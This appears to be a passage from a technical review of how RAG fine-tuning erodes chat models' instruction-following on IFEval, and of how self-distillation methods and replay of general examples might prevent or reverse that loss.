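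### Signs of brevity in the CRAG results

CRAG is a factual question-answering benchmark, so its targets are probably brief, though Huang and colleagues don't give their length. Their other scores offer indirect evidence about the trained models' answers. They scored ChatRAGBench and BioASQ by F1, which rewards words shared with a reference answer and penalises both missing and surplus words. Becoming terser should help when the reference is short and hurt when it is long. ChatRAGBench has fairly short references, while those for BioASQ are summaries of a few sentences. These are the changes after LoRA training:

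| Model and training data | ChatRAGBench | BioASQ | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | +7.9 | −7.1 | −23.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, CRAG | −5.0 | +7.1 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAG-Instruct | +10.8 | −0.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAG-Instruct | −0.8 | +9.4 | −11.5 |

After CRAG training, Qwen lost a great deal of instruction-following, and its scores moved as they would if its answers had become shorter. Llama's scores moved the opposite way, and it lost little. A difference in answer length could explain why the same data affected the two models so differently. But after RAG-Instruct training, Llama lost more on IFEval than Qwen did, with no sign that its answers had become shorter. Shorter answers may therefore explain Qwen's largest loss but not the others.

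Shorter answers also don't always make a model worse at following instructions, as Thede and colleagues' results for Gemma showed. Perhaps Gemma still gave long answers when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

### How a habit could spread to ordinary prompts

It is not obvious why a model should give short answers to prompts without documents when it learned to do so only with documents. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a possible mechanism from work on factual recall. They built a small network that stores facts as pairs, each with a key (the subject) and a value (the answer). All keys have a common component, and the number α measures how much they share. When the network learns a set of new facts, the internal state hₐ of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

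dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts, meaning the direction in which a change in their internal states would raise the loss fastest. If all the new answers lie in one region of the vocabulary, their error signals largely agree, so training pushes every old fact the same way. If the answers are spread out, the signals mostly cancel.

By analogy, RAG prompts and ordinary requests share a chat format, and both are often questions. If all the RAG answers are brief, training pushes the model towards brevity on average, and the common component could carry that effect over to the Rome prompt. More varied answers would weaken the effect. Applying Palit and colleagues' result to answer length is speculative, because they tested recall of facts about fictitious people.

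Experiments published in 2026 show more directly that a style learned from one kind of task can spread to others. Researchers trained several models on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests. After training on Llama-8B's answers, Qwen models stopped using their usual mathematical and text formatting, even on maths problems unrelated to the training data.

In one variation, the models wrote answers while instructed to talk like a pirate, then trained on those answers with the instruction removed. Their IFEval scores fell, while their other abilities declined little or not at all. Training on a uniform style can therefore lower IFEval scores even when the model wrote the training text itself and the prompts contain no documents.

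The same researchers found that a model can keep two styles apart if the training data include a cue. They put one label in the system prompt for examples with the model's own answers and another for examples with a different model's answers. Maths performance then suffered only under the second label. Retrieved documents could serve as such a cue, but a pure RAG dataset has no examples without them, so it doesn't train the model to give short answers only when the prompt includes documents.

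### Is the ability erased or suppressed?

If RAG training erases instruction-following, a developer has to teach it again, but if it only suppresses the ability, a small correction might bring it back. No published study appears to have tested which of these happens in a RAG-trained model, though several have tested the same question for other abilities.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, fine-tuned Llama-2 models on general instructions for ten epochs (complete passes over the data). They then took copies saved at different points in the fine-tuning and trained them for one epoch on ordinary web text. They chose text that the original model already predicted well because they wanted to restore the model's earlier writing patterns without adding knowledge.

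After the first few epochs of fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B's scores on MMLU and ARC were lower than before, but the web text raised them to about the original level or higher. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call this "pseudo forgetting". After about four epochs, the scores no longer recovered fully, which they call "actual forgetting". The 13-billion-parameter model reached that point after only two epochs.

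Zhang, Cao and colleagues also found that, within a few updates, the model gave more than 95% probability to answers in the right format, while its choice among those answers kept changing. CRAG training, with fewer than 170 updates, could therefore be long enough for a model to adopt a new answer style. The single pass over CRAG also makes pseudo forgetting more plausible, although their study tested multiple-choice knowledge and used full fine-tuning with a much lower learning rate.

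Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They attribute many drops in performance to a loss of "task alignment", meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. The first updates on a new task can cause this loss. Freezing the bottom layers of the network substantially reduced the damage in four settings.

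*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that this alignment often depends on only the first few tokens of an answer. If so, retraining only the output layers could restore performance. For example, a RAG-trained model might begin its answer to the Rome prompt with "Mild weather" instead of a bullet point, even if it could have completed the list after a correct start.

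Hidden abilities can sometimes return without special training. When Palit and colleagues trained a language model on new facts, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the training continued, and then slowly declined. In their small network, the common shift shrank once it began to make the new facts harder to tell apart. In a larger model trained on artificial data, removing this shift eliminated the collapse. It could not repair the later decline, which came from changes to individual facts.

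Huang and colleagues describe no such recovery on IFEval in their ten-epoch CRAG run, but the model may not have lost the ability to follow instructions. A general tendency towards short answers would help on CRAG throughout training, so there might be nothing to reverse it.

The 2026 experiments with other models' answers provide the clearest evidence of recovery. Training on ordinary chat answers had sharply lowered some models' scores on hard maths problems. The researchers then trained those models a little more on chat answers that the models had written before the damage. This usually restored most of the lost performance, even though the answers were unrelated to the maths tests. Full fine-tuning gave a similar result for Qwen, while Llama-70B recovered only partly.

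In a second test, which needed no further training, the researchers began a damaged Qwen model's answer with some of the original Qwen's words and let it continue. The damaged Qwen improved much more quickly than a Llama model given the same openings, so the openings weren't simply giving away the solution.

These results don't transfer directly to IFEval. Most of the models in those experiments kept their IFEval scores, so there was little lost instruction-following ability to recover. The experiments also used only 200 problems per benchmark, too few to reliably detect a loss of a few points. CRAG may also teach a much narrower habit than the chat data, which contained a wide range of requests and answers.

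### A recovery test for RAG training

A similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after CRAG training would take little compute. Researchers could collect the original model's answers to a few hundred everyday requests without format constraints, then briefly train the CRAG-trained model on them, measuring its IFEval score every few updates.

If the score quickly returned to nearly 72%, its level before CRAG training, the model's ability to follow instructions had mostly survived, because such a small set of unrelated answers could hardly have taught it from scratch. The researchers could check this by giving the same examples to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning. If the base model improved just as much, the examples would be teaching the skill, and the recovered score would be weak evidence that it had survived.

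Researchers would also need to measure CRAG again. If IFEval recovered only as the CRAG score fell back towards −13, the extra training might be undoing the RAG training. If both scores were high, the model could evidently use documents and follow instructions at the same time, and ordinary RAG training had not produced that combination.

Slow or incomplete recovery would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that training had erased part of the ability or that the chosen examples were a poor way to restore it. To help distinguish between these explanations, researchers could start the damaged model's answers with a few of the original model's words and count only the instructions that those words hadn't already satisfied. If the model then completed the three bullet points about Rome, it could still follow the instruction and had been failing because of how it began its answer.

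## Does training on the model's own answers prevent the loss?

If unfamiliar target answers push a model away from its original behaviour, one remedy is to let the model write the targets itself. Huang and colleagues ran what appears to be the only test of this remedy that used RAG data and included IFEval. They found that it restored only about a quarter of the instruction-following that Qwen2.5-7B had lost in CRAG training, and cut the model's gain on CRAG by a fifth. Results on other tasks are often much better. Newer methods correct the model on text that it writes during training.

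### Why a familiar answer changes the model less

Each training step pushes the target token's logit up by 1 minus its current probability, and pushes every other token's logit down by that token's probability. In the Oberoi example, the original model begins its answer with "The" with a probability of 0.7, "Delhi" with 0.2 and "Based" with 0.1. These are the pushes from two possible targets:

| First token of the target | Push on "The" | Push on "Delhi" | Push on "Based" | Overall size |
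|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delhi" | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 | 1.07 |
| "The" | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.37 |

The overall size is the square root of the sum of the squares. The push is about a third as strong when the target starts the way the model would have started. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the same relationship, in which training moves the model towards each target token in proportion to how unlikely the model was to write it.

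Weaker pushes on the logits can still change the weights as much as stronger ones. Huang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so shrinking every gradient to a third would leave the steps about as large as before. It matters more whether the pushes are in the same direction. If every target is a bare fact, they all move the model towards shorter answers, whereas pushes from random samples of the model's own distribution cancel out on average. For example, if the model gives "Delhi" a probability of 20%, "Delhi" would be the target 20% of the time and get a push of +0.8. It would get a push of −0.2 the other 80% of the time, so the average would be 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.

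However, if the targets' effects cancelled out perfectly, the model would learn nothing. A useful method has to correct the model's wrong answers while changing its wording as little as possible.

A model can assign a very low probability to a reference answer even when its own answer makes the same point. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (Gupta, Nandwani et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks whether registering a car requires insurance, and a document from New York State contains the answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the human-written reference a log-probability of −109.9. Its own answer made the same point in more words and had a log-probability of −2.4. A model's own output will naturally score well, but a difference of more than 100 nats for the same content shows how much of the training loss can come from phrasing.

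### SDFT: rewriting the target answer

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model rephrase each reference answer before training. For the Oberoi question, it would work like this:

1. The developer gives the model the question, the three documents and the reference answer, "Delhi", and asks it to write its own response with the reference as a guide.
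2. The model writes, say, "The Oberoi Group has its head office in Delhi."
3. A program checks that the new answer agrees with the reference. If the model had written "Mumbai", the program would discard the rewrite and keep "Delhi" as the target.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the question and documents, with the accepted answer as the target. The reference no longer appears in the prompt.

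In this example, the original model gave "Delhi" a low probability mainly because it was more likely to start with a full sentence. After the words "has its head office in", a model with the first document in its context may well give "Delhi" a probability near 1. The rewritten target therefore removes most of the distribution gap without changing the fact.

The check in step 3 depends on the task. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues extracted the final number from the rewritten solution and compared it with the reference answer. A RAG dataset would need a check for names and dates, and another for refusals, since a model can say that the documents don't contain the answer in many ways.

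Using the reference answer when a rewrite fails the check keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but it leaves the examples the model finds hardest in their unfamiliar wording. If most rewrites fail, SDFT becomes ordinary fine-tuning plus the heavy compute used to generate the rewrites.

### The 2024 results on Llama-2

Yang and colleagues mostly tested SDFT on Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, using LoRA. None of the training was RAG training. They measured general helpfulness with an early version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The original Llama won 66.04% of the comparisons. These are the win rates after training:

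| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.38 | 66.73 |
| OpenFunctions (calling software tools) | 35.49 | 67.66 |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 76.52 | 76.09 |
| Alpaca (mixed instructions) | 27.62 | 65.07 |
| Dolly (mixed instructions) | 22.09 | 61.60 |
| LIMA (mixed instructions) | 41.34 | 59.38 |
| OpenHermes (mixed instructions) | 65.28 | 72.91 |

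SDFT prevented nearly all of the very large losses after training on GSM8K, OpenFunctions and Alpaca. The model also learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary training. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.4% to 31.9% with ordinary training and to 34.4% with SDFT.

SDFT didn't protect every skill well. Ordinary training on MagiCoder cut the model's tool-use score from 19.6% to 3.6%, and with SDFT it still fell to 8.0%. For a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on OpenFunctions improved the AlpacaEval win rate even without SDFT. It rose from 75.34% to 79.75% with ordinary training and to 82.24% with SDFT.

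AlpacaEval scores answers by whether a judge prefers them, and a judge will probably dislike a chat model that has learned to answer everything as tersely as a mathematics answer key. SDFT replaces that style with the model's own, so we should expect a large recovery on this test. IFEval measures something narrower, whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Yang and colleagues didn't use it.

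They also varied the share of rewritten answers in the training data, from none to all of them. As the share increased, scores on mathematics, safety and AlpacaEval improved, the weights changed less, and the model's answers stayed closer to the original model's. This trend is better evidence than a single comparison between two datasets.

These results don't establish that smaller shifts in the model's answers preserved its skills. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity of the answers on a set of harmful requests, most of which the original model refused. A tuned model that kept refusing would give similar answers, so measuring similarity was close to measuring safety. The rewritten answers may also have contained more explanation than the reference answers, which could have helped for reasons unrelated to the distribution gap.

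### SDFT on RAG data

Huang and colleagues applied SDFT to both of their RAG datasets. This table compares it with plain LoRA, the method they used for the untreated models:

| Model and training data | IFEval, LoRA | IFEval, SDFT | CRAG, LoRA | CRAG, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | 48.80 | 54.71 | 8.76 | 4.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAG-Instruct | 63.77 | 66.73 | −7.19 | −17.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, CRAG | 70.98 | 69.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
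| Llama-3-8B, RAG-Instruct | 64.33 | 66.73 | −22.47 | −19.48 |

After CRAG training, Qwen had lost a net 125 IFEval prompts, and SDFT recovered 32 of them. The other three differences are between 8 and 16 prompts, small enough to be due to chance. Two of the figures may also contain a copying error. After RAG-Instruct training, Qwen and Llama have identical SDFT scores on both IFEval (66.73) and ChatRAGBench (29.90), which would be a surprising coincidence.

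Qwen's improvement came with less learning from CRAG. Its CRAG score started at −13.11 and rose 17.5 points with SDFT, compared with 21.9 points after ordinary training. With RAG-Instruct, the gain disappeared and the model ended up below its starting point. Similarly, Llama's BioASQ score rose from 52.94% to 60.00% after ordinary training on CRAG but stayed at 52.94% with SDFT.

Other skills recovered better than instruction-following. Qwen originally scored 69.56% on MATH. After CRAG training, it scored 69.26% with SDFT and 65.64% with plain LoRA. So the rewritten answers preserved some of the model's ability to write out long solutions, even though the model still failed many IFEval prompts.

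SDFT recovered only a quarter of the loss here, though it had restored nearly all of the AlpacaEval win rate in 2024. One possible reason is that the rewriting changed the answers very little. A model that sees "Delhi" as its reference might write "Delhi" again, and Huang and colleagues don't report the length of the rewritten answers or how many failed the check. The high learning rate and the lack of format requests in the data may also have done damage that rewriting couldn't prevent.

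Misrahi and colleagues used Mistral-7B to generate their fuller answers, so one of their three models was trained on its own text. Because that experiment has no IFEval scores, Huang and colleagues' four comparisons remain the main evidence on instruction-following.

### Keeping the answers that were already right

Selective self-rehearsal, Gupta and colleagues' method, lets the model answer each training question without seeing the reference. A second model then judges whether the answer is as good as the reference. If it is, it becomes the target, and otherwise the reference does. The training loss is

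L = −Σ log P(own answer | x) − Σ log P(reference | x)

where the first sum covers the questions the model answered acceptably and the second covers the rest.

This approach suits training a model to decline unanswerable questions. With all three documents, a model will probably answer the Oberoi question correctly, so it trains on its own answer. Without the first document, it might guess "Mumbai" because of the passage about the Taj Mahal Palace, in which case it trains on a reference answer saying that the documents don't give the city. The model therefore trains on unfamiliar wording only where its behaviour has to change.

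Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about documents, after swapping in wrong documents to create unanswerable questions. They then tested it on MultiDoc2Dial and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Selective self-rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling answerable from unanswerable questions, MultiDoc2Dial | 63.5% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
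| The same, MuSiQue | 69.8% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| Human rating of answers (0 to 4), MultiDoc2Dial | 2.60 | 3.03 | 2.95 |
| The same, MuSiQue | 2.47 | 1.83 | 2.78 |
| GSM8K (calculated from relative changes) | 44.7% | 30.8% | 42.1% |
| MMLU (calculated from relative changes) | 58.7% | 55.6% | 58.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than self-rehearsal on the data it was meant for. But on the unfamiliar MuSiQue questions, human judges rated its answers below the original model's, and rated self-rehearsal's answers above both. The human ratings cover only 50 questions per dataset, but automatic tests on thousands of questions show the same pattern. Across GSM8K, MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 16.7% from the original model's, and self-rehearsal lowered them by 2.3%.

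The change in style is clearer than in the earlier results after training on a second dataset, Natural Questions, whose reference answers are short phrases. When someone asked what to do after a change in income, the ordinarily trained model copied a heading from the document, "Recalculate my monthly payment", without changing "my" to "your". The self-rehearsal model explained in full sentences how to request a new calculation.

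Such a model would presumably keep more of its ability to write a list or reach a minimum length, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test instruction-following. They also didn't compare self-rehearsal with leaving out the questions the model already answers well. That comparison would show whether training on the model's own answers actively protects its old behaviour, or whether most of the benefit comes from not training on unfamiliar answers to those questions.

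The method has a simple loss function, but it requires more computing than training alone. Training took at most 12 hours on one GPU, while running the original model took up to 48 hours. The judging model can also make mistakes.

### Correcting the model as it writes

SDFT and selective self-rehearsal both prepare the target answers before training starts, so the answers gradually stop matching what the model would write as its weights change. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own outputs, the model's IFEval score fell. The lab attributes the drop to random variation between batches, which moves the model slightly at first, so that the fixed dataset no longer matches it. The cancellation described above therefore holds only on average and at the start of training.

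On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the model write new text throughout training. The model being trained, the student, samples an answer, and a second model, the teacher, calculates how probable each token in that answer would have been if the teacher had been writing. The penalty for a token is

log P(token, student) − log P(token, teacher)

Training lowers the probability of tokens with a high penalty. Suppose the student is the model that has already drifted towards short answers, and it starts an answer with "The" with probability 0.4, "Delhi" with 0.5 and "Based" with 0.1. The teacher is the original model, which gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the student samples "Delhi", the penalty is ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If it samples "The", the penalty is ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ −0.56, which acts as a reward. The average penalty over the student's own choices is 0.234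 nats, the same KL divergence as in the earlier example. On-policy distillation therefore reduces this divergence directly, on text that the student is likely to write.

Thinking Machines Lab applied the method to a problem close to RAG training. It wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions, so it trained Qwen3-8B on the documents and tested its knowledge of them and its IFEval performance. Training on the documents weakened the model's assistant behaviour, and the lab then used on-policy distillation to restore it. The model learned to predict the documents themselves, unlike in RAG training, but the same order would work for RAG too, with training on documents first and then distillation from the original model on ordinary requests.

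A teacher that only reproduces the old behaviour can't teach the new task. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) solve this by using the same model as teacher and student, but adding a worked example of a correct answer to the teacher's prompt. Given the Oberoi question and documents, the student might write "The Oberoi Group has its head office in Mumbai." The teacher would have written nearly the same sentence, so it barely penalises the opening words, but it gives "Mumbai" a low probability, which concentrates the correction there.

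Shenfeld and colleagues' method has the same name as Yang and colleagues', self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), but works differently. Yang and colleagues rewrite the dataset once and then train on it in the ordinary way, while Shenfeld and colleagues use no fixed target text and correct whatever the student model writes. Shenfeld and colleagues report higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning, for both new skills and new knowledge. They also report that one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

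*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes this method from two similar ones. Like this method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) shows the teacher the correct answer, but it was designed for mathematics questions. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) gives the teacher feedback from the task, such as an error message, which is useful when no one has written a correct answer.

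According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, this kind of distillation succeeds when two conditions are met: the student and teacher must have compatible thinking patterns, and the teacher must offer abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in training. For RAG, a copy of the student with the right answer in its prompt seems to meet both, since it shares the student's style and can use that answer to identify the reliable document. No one appears to have published an experiment that uses such a teacher on CRAG and measures IFEval.

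### Instruction-following after RESD

*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available IFEval figures for self-distillation of this type. Its method, RESD, extends SDPO to tasks that a model almost always fails at first. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short analysis of what went wrong and adds general lessons to a running list called the playbook. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model with the analysis and playbook in its prompt, corrects the student's attempt token by token.

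They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking separately on three tasks and reported the share of IFEval prompts it passed, averaged over four attempts:

| Training task | Accuracy on the task, before → after | IFEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs that recognise patterns | 0.4 → 35.8 | 82.50 → 83.75 |
| Simulating bouncing objects | 0.0 → 4.3 | 82.50 → 83.25 |
| Labelling terms in financial filings | 39.3 → 53.7 | 82.50 → 80.50 |

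The first row is encouraging because the model learned a great deal and lost no measurable instruction-following. In the second row, the model learned so little that its stable IFEval score is weaker evidence that this training prevents the loss. The last task is the most like RAG, since the model has to extract information from a supplied text, and it is the only one after which IFEval fell.

These scores appear to come from about 100 prompts instead of IFEval's full 541, since every average is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points and every best-of-four score is a whole percentage. That is too few prompts to distinguish the 2-point drop or the small rises from chance.

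Zhang and colleagues also didn't include ordinary fine-tuning for comparison. They used a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate Huang and colleagues used for full fine-tuning on CRAG, and supervised training at that rate might have preserved IFEval scores too. The results show that a model can learn a new skill through self-distillation and still follow instructions, but they don't show that self-distillation is the reason.

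### Who should write the answers?

If familiarity protects a model, training on its own answers should do less harm than training on answers from a different model, even a better one. When Thinking Machines Lab added general chat examples to its document training, answers from Qwen3-8B, the model it was training, preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, compared text from more models, but in a much more artificial setting. They had four models generate text without any prompt and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, on about 5 million tokens from each. Qwen2.5-0.5B's scores on reasoning, mathematics and code improved most when it trained on its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B came second, ahead of text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with different training. Text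 from Llama-3.2-1B helped least and often lowered the scores.

High probability alone did not explain why familiar text helped in this experiment. Two sets of text, one by Qwen and one by Llama, had nearly the same average loss under the Qwen student (9.10 and 9.01 nats per token), yet only Qwen's own text clearly helped. However, a loss of 9 nats corresponds to a token probability of about 1 in 8,000. Both sets were strange text sampled at a high temperature, so the comparison may not carry over to normal answers.

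Training a model on its own text can still harm it. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B this way, its programming score dropped substantially. Two sets of models described earlier were also harmed: Chen, Razin and colleagues' Llama trained on its own correct answers, and the models trained on their own pirate-style answers. The prompt used to generate the answers evidently matters, and SDFT uses a rewriting prompt that the model will never see in deployment.

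*Industrial-Instruction*, the Panasonic study, seems to conflict with the idea that training on answers closer to the model's own reduces the loss. The student's MMLU score fell from 72.13% to 70.87% after training on data generated by Qwen3-30B, a related model, but only to 72.08% with data from Claude, another company's model.

But the target answers in that study were lists of option letters for multiple-choice questions, and a target such as "B, C" contains almost no wording that could be familiar or unfamiliar to the student. Qwen and Claude differed mainly in the questions they wrote and in how often they marked the right options. The researchers discarded 43% of Qwen's examples for formatting faults but only 0.5% of Claude's, so the Claude version also had about twice as many training examples. Since the student wrote neither dataset, the result is better evidence for using clean data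 than against training on self-written answers.

A developer with several possible sources of training answers can test them on a small sample. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) show the model one of its own answers to a different question as an example of style, then measure how well it predicts each candidate answer. In one case, when Mistral-7B was being taught school mathematics, Claude's direct answers scored higher without the style example, but step-by-step answers gave better results after training (62.7% against 59.2%). Scores measured with the example ranked the two correctly.

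Choosing answers this way raised average accuracy to 64.19%, only 0.66 points higher than always using the best single source. Ren and colleagues measured accuracy on the trained task but did not measure forgetting. A developer could therefore use their method at most to shortlist sources of answers for a RAG dataset, and would still have to train on each candidate and run IFEval.

### Where self-written answers fail

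Some applications need a format that the model wouldn't choose. A program might expect the Oberoi answer as a JSON object (a standard format for structured data) with a single field for the city. A model asked to write its own response may add a friendly introduction that makes the output unreadable to the program. Huang and colleagues name strict formats such as JSON as a weakness of SDFT. Yang and colleagues' results for OpenFunctions show that the problem is avoidable, since the model produced correct function calls slightly more often after SDFT (36.6%) than after ordinary training (34.8%). The check on each rewrite has to cover format as well as content.

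Rewriting the answers as full sentences won't work when the training is meant to teach a short format, such as one-word answers. A company that wants that format could instead state it in each training prompt, so that the model learns to answer briefly only when instructed to.

Facts that the model doesn't know are harder to handle this way, as in RAFT's distractor-only examples. SDFT could still turn "Delhi" into a natural sentence, because the rewriting prompt contains the reference answer. But the training prompt doesn't, so "Delhi" becomes improbable again. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, that one token contributes 4.6 nats to the loss, no matter how probable the rest of the sentence is. Selective self-rehearsal would replace the model's guess with the reference answer.

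On-policy distillation can fail to teach such a fact. Thinking Machines Lab's version scores only the tokens that the student samples, so a student that never writes "Delhi" gets no reward for it. The lab notes that a model lacking the knowledge often starts with zero probability of producing the relevant words, so the lab trained on the documents first. That first stage is ordinary fine-tuning, and it carries the risk to instruction-following that the distillation was supposed to remove.

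Finally, a model that writes its own training data can train on its own mistakes. Suppose it rewrites "Delhi" as "The Oberoi Group has its head office in Delhi, where it employs 3,000 people," and no document gives the number of employees. A check that looks only for the city accepts the sentence, and training on it makes the model more likely to add details that aren't in the documents. Errors in the reference answers also carry over, because SDFT prompts the model to follow them. For RAG data, the check should compare the whole answer with the retrieved documents, which is slower and requires a judge that can read them reliably.

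## Does adding general instruction examples prevent the loss?

Rewriting the answers in a RAG dataset doesn't change its prompts, which look nothing like the request about Rome. Replay mixes general requests like that one, with their answers, into the training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

General instruction examples have had mixed results in RAG training. Examples that Qwen2.5-7B wrote itself recovered about 40% of the instruction-following it lost when trained on CRAG, but almost none of what it lost when trained on RAG-Instruct. Adding format requests to the RAG questions produced much larger gains, but in different models that were learning to follow instructions for the first time.

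### Replay as a second loss

With replay, training tries to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

L = L(RAG) + λ L(general)

The first term is the usual loss on answers to questions that come with documents. The second term, which ordinary RAG training lacks, is the loss on answers to general requests, weighted by λ.

Marek and colleagues set λ directly, often at 10. Huang and colleagues mixed one general example with every nine RAG examples, which amounts to a λ of 1/9 if every example counts equally. But training software often averages the loss over tokens, so longer answers count more. If nine RAG answers have 5 tokens each and one general answer has 300, the general answer supplies 300 of the 345 scored tokens, or 87%. A 1:9 mix can therefore be light or heavy replay depending on answer lengths, which Huang and colleagues don't report.

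The obvious examples to replay are those that originally taught the model to follow instructions, but few outsiders have them. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama-3-Instruct but kept its instruction data private (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Magpie*). Developers without the original data can use public instruction data, have the model write general examples, or add new instructions to questions that come with documents.

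### Public instruction data

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites from human demonstrations. In place of Llama's unreleased data, they replayed examples from two public instruction datasets, OpenHermes and UltraChat. Accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and the general examples raised it by up to 4.5% (presumably percentage points). The general examples helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset, even though those demonstrations were closer to the task.

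So replay doesn't have to slow down learning of the new task. In experiments with much smaller models, Kotha and Liang found that replaying general web text improved performance on the new task as much as having up to 1.87 times as much data for it. Replay helped most when data like the new task's had been rare in earlier training. If Qwen2.5 had little practice with retrieved documents, as Huang and colleagues believe, adding general examples might even improve its RAG answers.

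Kotha and Liang mainly measured performance on the new task, though, and public data can damage old skills. In the Verilog experiment described earlier, Marek and colleagues found that training on public general text with the ordinary loss increased forgetting. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar distribution. Public chat answers could have the same effect on a model that would have answered differently. Thede and colleagues' legal training data included general instructions, but their Llama models still lost 13.5% of their instruction-following score.

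### Letting the model invent the requests

A model's own answers avoid that mismatch, but someone still has to supply the requests. MAGPIE, Xu and colleagues' method, gets those from the model too. Chat software normally puts a user's request between two markers, one that opens the user's turn and one that ends it and opens the assistant's. MAGPIE uses them like this:

1. A program gives the chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no request after it.
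2. The model continues the text, as it always does. Since a request usually follows that marker, it writes one, such as a question about what material to use for building a nest.
3. When the model signals the end of the request, the program adds the second marker and the model answers in the ordinary way.

Repeating this with random sampling produces a varied dataset. Xu and colleagues generated 4 million requests and answers with two Llama-3 models, using about 820 GPU hours. More than half of the requests generated by the larger model were for information, and most of the others were for creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics. A base Llama-3-8B trained on MAGPIE data scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the examples evidently capture much of what makes a chat model helpful.

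The method's success is a little surprising, because developers often train chat models only on the answers, leaving the requests out of the loss. Xu and colleagues report good requests even from such models, and guess that the models memorize what requests look like. Marek and colleagues were more doubtful and avoided the chat format. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker for the start of a text, and it wrote text resembling its pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, a history of Cinderella and the beginning of a Python program. A KL penalty on this text protected the model's knowledge scores as well as a penalty on public text did.

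When the added examples are the original model's own answers, the average push on a token's logit equals the original model's probability for that token minus the current model's. This difference is zero at the start of training, so the examples do little until the model drifts, and then they pull it back. If RAG training lowers the probability of beginning an ordinary answer with "The" from 0.7 to 0.4, the average push on "The" becomes +0.3.

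Marek and colleagues express the same relationship as a divergence. For text x sampled from the original model,

KL(original, tuned) = average of log P(x, original) − average of log P(x, tuned)

Training can't change the first average, and the second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary loss. Minimising this loss on such text therefore also minimises the KL divergence, but single samples give a noisier signal than comparing all the probabilities at each position.

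### MAGPIE in RAG training

Huang and colleagues tested MAGPIE at the 1:9 ratio on both of their datasets:

| Model and training data | IFEval, original | IFEval, no replay | IFEval, MAGPIE | CRAG, no replay | CRAG, MAGPIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | 71.90 | 48.80 | 58.04 | 8.76 | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAG-Instruct | 71.90 | 63.77 | 64.32 | −7.19 | −11.16 |
| Llama-3-8B, CRAG | 75.87 | 70.98 | 71.72 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
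| Llama-3-8B, RAG-Instruct | 75.87 | 64.33 | 69.50 | −22.47 | −11.76 |

Qwen lost a net 125 IFEval prompts after CRAG training, and replay recovered 50 of them, too many to be due to the choice of prompts. After RAG-Instruct training, replay recovered only 3 for Qwen. With replay, Llama gained 28 prompts after RAG-Instruct training, a borderline result, and 4 after CRAG training.

A shortage of general examples can't explain Qwen's poor result on RAG-Instruct, because a 1:9 mix means about 4,400 MAGPIE examples for RAG-Instruct but fewer than 300 for CRAG. Perhaps CRAG taught Qwen a simple habit that a few hundred ordinary answers could correct, such as answering briefly, which its other scores suggested. However, Llama recovered most on RAG-Instruct, where its scores showed no sign of shorter answers.

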